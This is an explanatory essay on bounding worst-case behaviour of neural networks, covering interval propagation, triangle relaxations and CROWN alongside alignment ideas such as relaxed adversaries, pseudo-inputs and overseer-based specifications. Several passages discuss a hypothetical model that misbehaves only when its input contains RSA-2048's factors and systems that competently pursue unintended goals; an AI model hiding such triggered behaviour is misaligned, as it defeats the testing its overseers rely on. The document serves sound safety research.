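# Convex relaxations in neural network verification compared with relaxed adversaries in AI alignment

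## What it means to relax a worst-case question

Researchers in neural network verification, a branch of computer science, try to prove properties of a trained network for every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, also want such results, because a system that goes badly wrong once in a hundred million cases may do irreversible damage. In both fields there are far too many possible inputs to search, so researchers replace the real inputs with a larger set that is easier to search, which they call relaxation. They do this in quite different ways, though, and finding no failures means much more in verification than in alignment.

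### Networks, inputs and the harm score

A neural network is a function that chains together many simple functions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that takes a single number x and computes max(0, 2x + 1). Like most networks, it combines a linear map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, with a nonlinear step. Here the nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Larger networks stack such pairs in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The numbers in the internal layers are called activations. The difficulty of finding a network's largest output over a box of inputs comes entirely from the nonlinear steps, because without them the whole network would be a single linear map, whose maximum is easy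 to compute.

The example below is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two activations, a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is a₁ + 2a₂.

A worst-case question about a network needs an input region, the set of inputs for which the property must hold, and a harm score, a number that depends on the network's output and exceeds a fixed threshold exactly when the property fails. In the small network, the region is the interval from −1 to 1 and the output itself can serve as the harm score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The input region is the set of sensor readings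 that describe such an encounter, and a natural harm score is the margin by which "clear of conflict" ranks ahead of the best alternative in the network's output, with a threshold of 0. For image classifiers, the usual region is a small box around one picture, containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some ε.

### Why testing does not settle it

Developers usually measure a failure rate by drawing inputs from some distribution and counting how often the harm score exceeds the threshold. The worst-case claim is that no input in the region has a score above the threshold, or equivalently that the largest harm score over the region, the true maximum, is no higher than the threshold. This claim does not depend on a distribution, so it is false for a network that fails on even one input in a billion, despite that network's excellent failure rate.

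*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) calculates the risk that remains after clean tests in a favourable case, where every step is independent, training and deployment look exactly alike, and all values of the model's per-step reliability are equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). A million clean tests therefore leave a risk of about 1% over the next ten thousand uses, and about one half over the next million. If deployment differs from training, or if somebody picks the inputs to cause trouble, clean tests do not provide even this modest assurance.

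Testing more densely does not prove that a property holds for every admissible input. Each test checks only one input vector, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A grid with a hundred values for each of just ten input numbers has 10²⁰ points, and testing all of them would still leave the inputs between them unchecked.

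A smarter approach is to use gradients to search for the bad input. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), though here it ascends, because the aim is to raise the score. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to the study of robustness. The search starts at a random point in the region and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the score, and if the new point lies outside the region, it projects it back to the nearest allowed point. In symbols, x becomes Π(x + α·sign(∇h(x))), where h is the harm score, α the step size and Π the projection. Once the score stops rising, the search restarts from another point.

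Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final scores clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that they could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher values.

Such isolated maxima can exist. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular planted inputs by a slim margin while classifying everything nearby correctly. They attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, and with a suite of other attacks, and kept only the 206 violations that these attacks failed to find. Some were in networks with only ten input dimensions. In two networks examined closely, the planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from an input that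 the network classified correctly, inside boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 units from the centre in each direction. The experiment shows that a long attack can find nothing even when a violation exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such violations, because these networks were built to hide them.

### Why exact checking is hard

An exact method exists for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and checking whether the score can exceed the threshold becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But each on/off pattern is a separate case, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 10⁹⁰ for a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs.

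Probably no algorithm avoids this blow-up in general, because the problem is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these hardest problems. Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three alternatives is true. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can represent a clause. The input for "not x" is 1 − x. A network that adds up the clauses can output the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for deciding which outputs a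 network can reach would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

That argument needs every input to be 0 or 1, but real inputs can take any value in between. Katz and colleagues added a small component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does not, and replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a solution is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input, without showing that an input of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, then solve the resulting linear program. The original conclusion still holds, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if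 the number of ReLUs is capped.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues still proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs because their algorithm could leave many of the ReLUs unsplit. Any violation has a short witness, the bad input, but nobody knows a kind of witness for safety, meaning the absence of violations, that is always short.

### Trapping the true maximum between two numbers

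If the true maximum is out of reach, one can still trap it. The reachable set is the set of all activations or outputs that some input in the region really produces. An over-approximation is a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. The largest harm score over an over-approximation can only be equal to or higher than the true maximum, and if the larger set has a convenient shape, that score is easy to compute or to bound from above. This gives the ordering on which everything else rests:

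value found by an attack on real inputs ≤ true maximum ≤ bound from a sound relaxation

The left-hand inequality holds because the attack ran the network on a real input, and no real input beats the maximum.

In the small network, the PGD result, the true maximum and the upper bound all differ. Starting from x = 0.3, PGD moves right, because the score rises in that direction, and stops at x = 1 with a score of 1. The true maximum is 2, at x = −1. PGD would have found it from a start to the left of 0, which is why people use restarts. The upper bound is 3, because the score is a₁ + 2a₂ and each activation lies between 0 and 1. This bound allows every pair (a₁, a₂) in the full square, but the reachable pairs form only two of its edges, because one of the two activations is always 0. The score of 3 occurs at the corner (1, 1), which no x produces.

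| Threshold | The truth | What attack and bound establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The property fails | The attack finds a violation |
| 1.5 | The property fails | Nothing: the attack misses the violation |
| 2.5 | The property holds | Nothing: the bound is too loose to prove it |
| 3.5 | The property holds | The bound proves it |

At a threshold of 2.5, the corner (1, 1) is a false alarm, a violation that exists only in the enlarged set. Someone who sees only the attack value of 1 and the bound of 3 cannot distinguish this case from the one with a threshold of 1.5. Telling them apart requires a better attack or a tighter bound.

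Verification papers often minimize a margin instead of maximizing a harm score. Zhou and colleagues, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, check whether the smallest margin by which the correct class beats its strongest rival is above 0. If the harm score is the negative of this margin, the two formulations are equivalent, except that a margin of exactly 0 counts as a failure.

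A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe methods for passing bounds through the layers that are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" when the bound is too loose. Complete verifiers then split the problem into cases, and the computation required can grow exponentially.

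A false proof is much worse than no answer, and the scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct violation, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A reported proof can't be checked as quickly, and verifiers can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted violations to catch three well-known verifiers "proving" false properties. Two of the three used the same library, which treated the windows of an averaging layer as if they never overlapped and gave no warning when they did.

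Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the network runs on finite-precision hardware, so the verdict can change with the implementation when a score is extremely close to the threshold. Under the 2026 rules, a tool is not penalized for reporting a violation that appears only when the output is allowed an error of 0.0001, but such a violation cannot overturn another tool's proof.

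### Two uses of the word "relaxation"

To relax an optimisation problem is to loosen its constraints. This keeps all the old candidates and adds new ones, so the maximum can rise but cannot fall. Salman and colleagues relax each nonlinear step of a network by replacing the exact equation between its input and output with convex inequalities that the step always satisfies. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a computer can reliably find or bound the maximum of a linear score over such a set. The result is a convex relaxation, and its bound belongs on the right-hand side of the ordering.

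In alignment, researchers relax the adversary's task by no longer requiring it to produce an actual input. Hubinger, building on a proposal by Paul Christiano, considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had publicly factored. An adversary cannot construct that input during training, but it can describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and training can penalise the model for any misbehaviour that would be likely on such an input. Hubinger calls this kind of description a pseudo-input. Other researchers let the adversary alter the network's activations directly, without looking for an input that would produce them.

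The value that a relaxed adversary finds may be above or below the true maximum. Its search is heuristic and may stop well short of the largest value in its set, and the set may contain activations that no real input can produce. Suppose an adversary may place a₁ and a₂ anywhere in the square. If its search stalls at (0.4, 0.2), it reports 0.8, less than an ordinary attack found. If it reaches (1, 0.9), it reports 2.8, more than any real input can produce. A competent search would always reach 3 in a network this small, but with dozens of layers between the altered activations and the output, the result doesn't show how far the search stopped from the set's maximum. The set may also leave out some activations that real inputs produce, for instance if the adversary may only make small changes to activations from a sample of inputs. In that case, even an exhaustive search would not give an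 upper bound on the true maximum.

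## Stating the property and the inputs it must cover

Someone must write down the harm score and the input region before any search or proof can start. This takes a few lines of inequalities for an aircraft controller, but nobody has managed to do it for a language model that must never help cause a catastrophe.

### A specification that works

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks Katz and colleagues checked. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to the pilot's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers and outputs five scores, one each for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to run based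 on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time values, which makes 45 networks.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as linear constraints on these inputs and outputs. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching. A violation is any input for which all of the following hold:

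- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on.
- The pilot's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.
- The score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores.

The first four lines define the input region, and the last line defines the forbidden output. These definitions need no interpretation, but they cover less than the English summary suggests. Two aircraft approaching at these speeds are less than a second from meeting, and a proof of the property does not cover an intruder at 2,000 feet.

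| Property | Encounters covered | What the network must do | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder about 56,000 feet away or more, and much slower | Keep the "clear of conflict" score at or below 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, unresolved on 4 |
| 2 | The same | Never rank "clear of conflict" worst | Violated on 35 networks, proved on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder dead ahead and approaching | Never rank "clear of conflict" best | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
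| 7 | Any direction and heading, with large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Unresolved on the one network tested |
| 8 | Intruder behind, large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on the one network tested |

The violations of properties 2 and 8 led to opposite conclusions. For property 8, the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to imitate, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the specification was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. A verifier only checks a network against a list of inequalities, so someone who understands aircraft has to examine the violation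 to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. This review can reveal that a property is too strict, but not that it is too lax, because the verifier then returns a proof and there is no violation to examine.

Even these ten properties are a proxy for the real goal of preventing collisions. Whether aircraft collide depends on how they and their pilots respond to a series of advisories. Katz and colleagues left this to future work and suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of the situations in which a collision cannot occur.

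The properties have stayed in use longer than the software that first checked them. Checking Property 1 alone took Katz and colleagues about 110 hours of computing. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still uses all ten properties, as 186 problems, and allows each tool 116 seconds per problem.

### The language verifiers read

Most verifiers accept properties in a common text format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists assertions about a network's inputs and outputs, built from comparisons, basic arithmetic, "and" and "or". The network is stored separately in a widely used format called ONNX. The verifier checks whether any input makes all the assertions true, so the assertions describe a violation, as in property 3, and a proof shows that no such input exists.

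*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version of VNN-LIB. Its syntax was not formally defined, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Its meaning was not formally defined either, so nobody could prove that a tool checked the intended property. It also allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array, and people who needed more had to modify the network. For example, the team behind one competition benchmark wanted to compare a controller's output with its input, so they added a connection that carries the input through to the output layer.

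In version 2.0, a query can refer to several networks, or several copies of one, and to activations in hidden layers. With two copies, a user can state that raising a certain input never lowers the output, or that similar inputs always get similar outputs. The user must also declare what kind of numbers the network uses. Choosing "real" lets the tool assume exact arithmetic, on the understanding that the result may be unsound for the network as it actually runs. Roy and colleagues gave every query a precise mathematical meaning and checked the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so they defined the meaning relative to an abstract interface, which someone must fill in for each version of ONNX.

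An assertion can still refer only to numbers that a network takes in or computes. A query also tests only whether some input satisfies its assertions, so it cannot express a claim such as "for every message the model sends, there is some action its operators can still take to shut it down" unless the possible actions are few enough to list.

### Writing "never helps cause a catastrophe"

A network only produces numbers, so a full specification of catastrophe would need a mathematical model of how those numbers affect the world and a statement of which effects are unacceptable. Even much milder failures are hard to define. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, concerns work with language models in which no computer program could determine what counted as a failure. The candidates below all replace the catastrophe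 with something a computer can calculate.

The simplest replacement is a property that forbids one token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. "This token never gets the highest score" has the same form as property 3, with perhaps 100,000 outputs instead of five. Most deployed models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so every token normally has some chance of appearing, and "never" has to become "with probability at most δ". Forbidding a string of k tokens requires k copies of the model, each of which receives the input and the part of the string already written.

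A proof that a model never outputs a forbidden string would require no judgement, so it would avoid a judge's errors. But the model could still give the same dangerous instructions in other words, in another language or in code. It can also use an alarming word harmlessly. The developer can get the same guarantee without a proof, by removing the token from the model's choices or blocking the string before it leaves the system. Forbidding a string makes more sense when the string is itself an action, such as a command that opens a valve, though a series of permitted commands may do the same damage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) ranks enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among the most important open problems.

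A learned judge could recognise harm in any wording. One can join the judge to the model, feeding the model's output to the judge, and verify the pair as a single network whose output is the judge's harm score. The competition already includes such a pair. A generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a picture of a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second learned network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires this estimate to be close to the distance requested. A proof would establish that the two networks agree, but the vehicle could still be at the wrong distance, because both networks could be wrong about the same picture.

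In another benchmark, a network predicts settings for an electric power grid, and added layers calculate how far these settings violate physical and engineering constraints. These layers use known formulas and need no training, so a proof about their output bounds the actual violations, as far as the formulas describe the grid. No such formula exists for judging whether text is catastrophic.

Joining a judge to a language model also produces a very large network. The model generates its reply one token at a time, so the combined network contains a copy of the model for each token, with a discrete choice of token between consecutive copies.

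Even if a proof succeeded, it would establish only that the judge approves every reply the model can give on the input region. The proof may fail for a safe model if the judge rejects harmless replies, and a dangerous model can pass if the judge misses some harmful ones. The judge's measured accuracy doesn't bound the risk of a dangerous model passing. Even if the judge misses only 1% of the harmful replies in a test set, every harmful reply from the model being verified may be of the kind the judge misses. Training the model until it passes could make this more likely.

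Most current work on language models uses a judge outside the network and defines harm by its verdict. One specification in *Lumos* (2025) covers a three-turn conversation of questions meant to elicit harmful answers, and holds only if an external judge finds all three responses safe. Another uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender, and the judge checks whether the two responses agree in meaning. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt satisfies a property, using an oracle to check each response. These guarantees apply to the judge's or oracle's verdict, and only ordinary testing connects that verdict to harm in the world.

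Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, worry that a learned judge may inherit the failure modes of the model it supervises. They instead have a language model break a requirement down into small logical constraints and a solver check whether an agent's behaviour satisfies them. This improved on language-model judges by an average of 16.6%. The solver's check is rigorous, but the language model can still mistranslate the requirement, and the solver can then prove that the behaviour satisfies the wrong constraints. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

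The specification can also constrain activations instead of words. Researchers can look for a vector d in a model's activation space along which harmful and harmless cases tend to differ. The specification is then d · a ≤ τ for every input, where a is the vector of activations at some layer and τ is a threshold. This is a single linear constraint on a hidden layer, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express, and the verifier can skip the later layers.

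A proof would establish only that this number stays below τ. It would follow that the model is harmless only if harmful behaviour always pushed the number above τ, which can't be established from the examples used to find the direction. A model might produce some rare kind of harm through different activations. It is safer to use the direction only as a guide. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction associated with harmful tokens and uses it to help bound the probability of harmful output for a fixed prompt, but a classifier decides which outputs count as harmful. A badly chosen direction may then weaken the result without changing the definition of harm.

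### A slow overseer as the specification

In 2018, Paul Christiano described two obstacles to verifying that an AI system never fails catastrophically: the complexity of the model and the lack of a specification. He did not think complexity was a hopeless problem, provided that developers could train the model to be easy to verify and needed to prove only an undemanding property that it satisfied with room to spare. The lack of a specification seemed at first sight like it might be impossible to overcome. He thought partial solutions to both problems might exist, and that people would have to combine them with other methods.

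One of his partial remedies is to use an overseer as the specification. The overseer might be a person with good tools and plenty of time, who can look at an input and an output and recognise a catastrophic mistake. A proof needs a mathematical object, so somebody must first train a model of this overseer. That model must also be reliable, but this is slightly easier to achieve because it never has to run in the finished product and can therefore be far slower. Verification would then establish that the fast model used in the product never does anything the overseer model classifies as catastrophic. The proof would inherit the overseer's own mistakes and any errors in the model of the overseer.

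Christiano's next remedy is to build up that trust in stages. He uses "amplification" to mean building a more capable overseer out of a weaker process, for instance by letting a person consult many copies of an AI assistant. A trusted model of the weaker process also provides a trusted model of the amplified overseer, which can serve as the specification for the next, more capable system. The first stage still needs a specification. Christiano suggested that this might be manageable if the stage involved only a narrow range of questions or a weaker model, or if some simple, explicit core of reasoning could replace the human. He also proposed doing without a conventional specification by extending a catastrophe checker to the larger set of moves open to a relaxed adversary.

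Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that passing guarantees from one model to another seemed possible in theory but would take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but consulting a careful overseer takes a lot of time and effort. With only limited access, one would have to extrapolate the overseer's judgement to every possible input.

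Christiano answered that a specification faster than the model would not help much anyway, since the verifier has to handle the model too. If the overseer takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take somewhat more as well. Shah accepted this but worried that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano doubted that this held in general. The property might be easy enough that even a random model satisfies it, or that every model has a close neighbour that does. In that case, if the task itself takes nearly all the model's capacity, verification may add little to the compute needed for training. Shah agreed that the extra compute was not inevitable and so not a clear obstruction.

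The exchange did not settle how much effort verification would take, which depends largely on what the overseer is. If the overseer is a model, a verifier that works from weights can calculate with the overseer's weights just as it does with those of the model under test. It then doesn't need a separate verdict on each input, so Shah's point about queries is somewhat weaker. If the overseer includes a real person, the verifier has no weights for that person, and every verdict requires a query.

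### Acceptability, a weaker standard

Christiano's hope for an easy property depends on requiring less of the system than good behaviour. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible.

Hubinger follows Christiano in calling the weaker standard "acceptability". It should be defined so that people can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make the original task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Acceptability could include not deceiving people, or remaining open to correction.

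A judge therefore only has to reject everything catastrophic. It may also reject many harmless things, so it doesn't have to find the exact line between safe and catastrophic. If a judge scores danger from 0 to 1, the specification can set the threshold for rejection at 0.01 instead of 0.5. Christiano hopes for a very wide margin of this kind. He counts a failure as catastrophic only if there is no recovering from it, even when it happens in a laboratory. For a wide margin to be practical, a model must be able to do its job inside it without much extra difficulty, and training must be able to find such a model. A wide margin helps with borderline cases, but not with a catastrophic plan that the judge confidently scores as 0.

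Hubinger also distinguishes between a model being acceptable and its overseer believing that it is. Around 2020, his leading candidate for an acceptability property was "demonstrably myopic", which roughly means that the model's objective can be shown to concern only its immediate output. Myopia is a property of how a model selects its outputs, so a constraint on any single output cannot capture it, and someone would still have to find the activations that reveal it.

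### Which inputs the proof must cover

The specification must also define the input region, and even a perfect harm score is of little use if that region leaves out the inputs that matter. The verification competition mostly uses small regions. In one of its image benchmarks, each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture may change by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual scale. Another covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a region covers one picture and its near-copies, so each new picture needs its own proof.

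A property can cover a larger region when the system has few inputs. The competition also includes controllers with two to six state variables, for which the property must hold throughout a bounded state space. Property 7 of ACAS Xu covers intruders up to 60,760 feet away, in any direction and with any heading.

For text, a verifier can work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens or sentences before processing them. A small ball around each word's embedding gives the verifier a continuous region, like the box around an image. But most points in the ball don't correspond to any word, and a synonym may lie outside it.

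A benchmark for small text classifiers is one attempt to choose a better shape for the input region. Its designers took a sentence, altered characters and words, had a language model rephrase it, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of all the versions. The box has 30 dimensions and contains many points that no sentence produces, so a verifier can report a failure that no real input would cause. The box may also leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated, so the verifier can miss a real failure just outside it.

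The most natural input region for a claim about catastrophe is all text up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Shorter strings add only about 0.001% to that total. There are 10^(1,000,000) possible prompts of 200,000 tokens.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, feeding in text and reading the output, needs in the worst case a number of queries proportional to the number of possible strings. They conclude that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all the strings that fit a certain pattern. A question template with two blanks and a thousand options for each yields only a million prompts, few enough for a computer to try them all, but an attacker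 can use prompts that don't fit the template.

A large number of inputs does not by itself stop a verifier that can read the weights. The box around a single image, with three possible settings for each of 3,072 colour values, contains up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures. This is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, and far more than the number of 20-token strings. But 3,072 intervals describe the box completely, and a verifier can calculate with them without checking each picture.

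One could do the same for text by taking the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all 100,000 tokens and using it at each of the 20 positions. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, 81,920 intervals cover every 20-token string. They also cover an enormous number of mixtures of tokens that no text can produce, so a proof is possible only if the harm score stays below its threshold on those too.

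## Computing a provable bound with a convex relaxation

Suppose we have a specification whose input region is a box and whose harm score a computer can calculate. A verifier must then find an upper bound on the score that holds everywhere in the box. The methods below all compute such a bound from an over-approximation, but they differ in how much of the network's structure they keep and how much computation they require.

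A network with two ReLUs is large enough to show how the methods differ. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. A linear layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the ReLUs output a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂). The harm score is a₁ + a₂, with a threshold of 2.5. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the same pair of ReLUs to compare two of the methods.

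This network is simple enough to solve exactly. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, the score equals

x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

Neither term can exceed 1, and the network outputs 2 whenever x₁ = 1, so the true maximum is 2. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5. Nobody can do this algebra for a network of realistic size, so it matters which of the general methods can prove the property.

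### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network from the input to the output, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. There are two rules:

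- For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed.
- For a ReLU, or any other increasing function, apply the function to both ends of the interval.

In the example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1. Each row of |W| is (1, 1), so z₁ and z₂ both get midpoint 0 and half-width 2, or the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn this into [0, 2]. Adding the two activations gives a score in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is above the threshold, so IBP cannot prove the property.

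The proof of soundness goes layer by layer. If every input xⱼ to a linear layer is within rⱼ of μⱼ, the i-th output differs from its new midpoint by the sum of Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) over all j, which is at most the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ in absolute value. An increasing activation function preserves order, so its output lies between its values at the two input limits. Each layer's intervals therefore contain the real values if the previous layer's did. The first intervals are the input region itself, so the intervals contain the real values after every layer.

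IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it treats the numbers within a layer as if they could vary independently, which makes its bound loose. A score of 4 would require z₁ and z₂ both to equal 2, but z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is never more than 2. The real pairs (z₁, z₂) fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and IBP replaces it with a square of twice the area. All of the excess comes from the linear layer, because the ReLU rule is exact for a single interval.

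The error compounds with depth. Applying this example's W twice doubles both inputs, so ten such linear layers multiply them by 32, and the outputs run from −32 to 32. IBP doubles the half-width at each layer, so its final interval runs from −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that the widths grow like powers of the spectral radius of |W|, the factor by which repeated multiplication by |W| eventually stretches a vector.

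Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss by merging the last linear layer with the harm score. Suppose a classifier's two outputs are a₁ + a₂ and a₁, and the score is their difference. Bounding the outputs separately gives an upper bound of 4 − 0 = 4 on the score. Subtracting first leaves a₂, which is at most 2. Merging helps only at the last layer, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be very weak on a network that wasn't trained with IBP in mind.

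### The triangle relaxation

To keep track of shared inputs, a method can leave the linear layers exactly as they are and relax only the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and its output a equals z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and a equals 0. Neither case needs any relaxation. In the remaining case, with l below 0 and u above it, the ReLU is called unstable, and three inequalities replace the equation a = max(0, z):

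- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together, the inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

The first two inequalities hold by the definition of a ReLU. For the third, if z is negative then a is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. If z is positive then a is z, and the right-hand side exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which cannot be negative because l is below 0 and z is at most u. Every actual pair (z, a) is therefore in the triangle, so the bound is sound.

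Maximising the score subject to the network's linear equations and these inequalities is a linear program. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The sum z₁ + z₂ simplifies to 2x₁, a relationship that IBP lost. This lowers the bound from 4 to 3, which is still too high to prove the property.

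The remaining excess comes from the triangles. At x = (1, 0), both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, but the upper line allows each to output 1.5. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l), or 1 in this example.

The triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains a single ReLU's graph between l and u, so a different convex shape for each ReLU would not tighten the bound. The bound is loose because the relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, for a fixed input it lets each activation take any value in its own range, regardless of the other's value. The smallest convex set containing every combination of x₁, x₂, a₁ and a₂ that the network can produce would give a bound of exactly 2, because a linear score is never higher on that set than its maximum over those combinations. Computing that set for a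 large network is as hard as the original problem.

### Backward substitution

A linear program for a realistic network has a variable for every activation, and solving one for each input and each wrong answer takes too long. CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, needs no solver. It gives each unstable ReLU one upper line and one lower line, and works backwards from the score:

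1. Write the score as a linear function of the last layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation with a line in its own input z. Use the upper line if its coefficient is positive and the lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each z with its exact formula in terms of the previous layer's activations, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
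5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box.

The last step is to compute the maximum of λ·x + c over the box. If the box has centre x₀ and extends ε in each direction, this maximum is λ·x₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of λ.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is a ≥ αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. This lower bound is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

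In the example, both activations have coefficient 1, so step 2 uses the upper lines and gives z₁/2 + 1 + z₂/2 + 1. Step 3 turns this into x₁ + 2, and step 5 gives 3. This matches the linear program's answer because the lower edges of the triangles do not affect the result.

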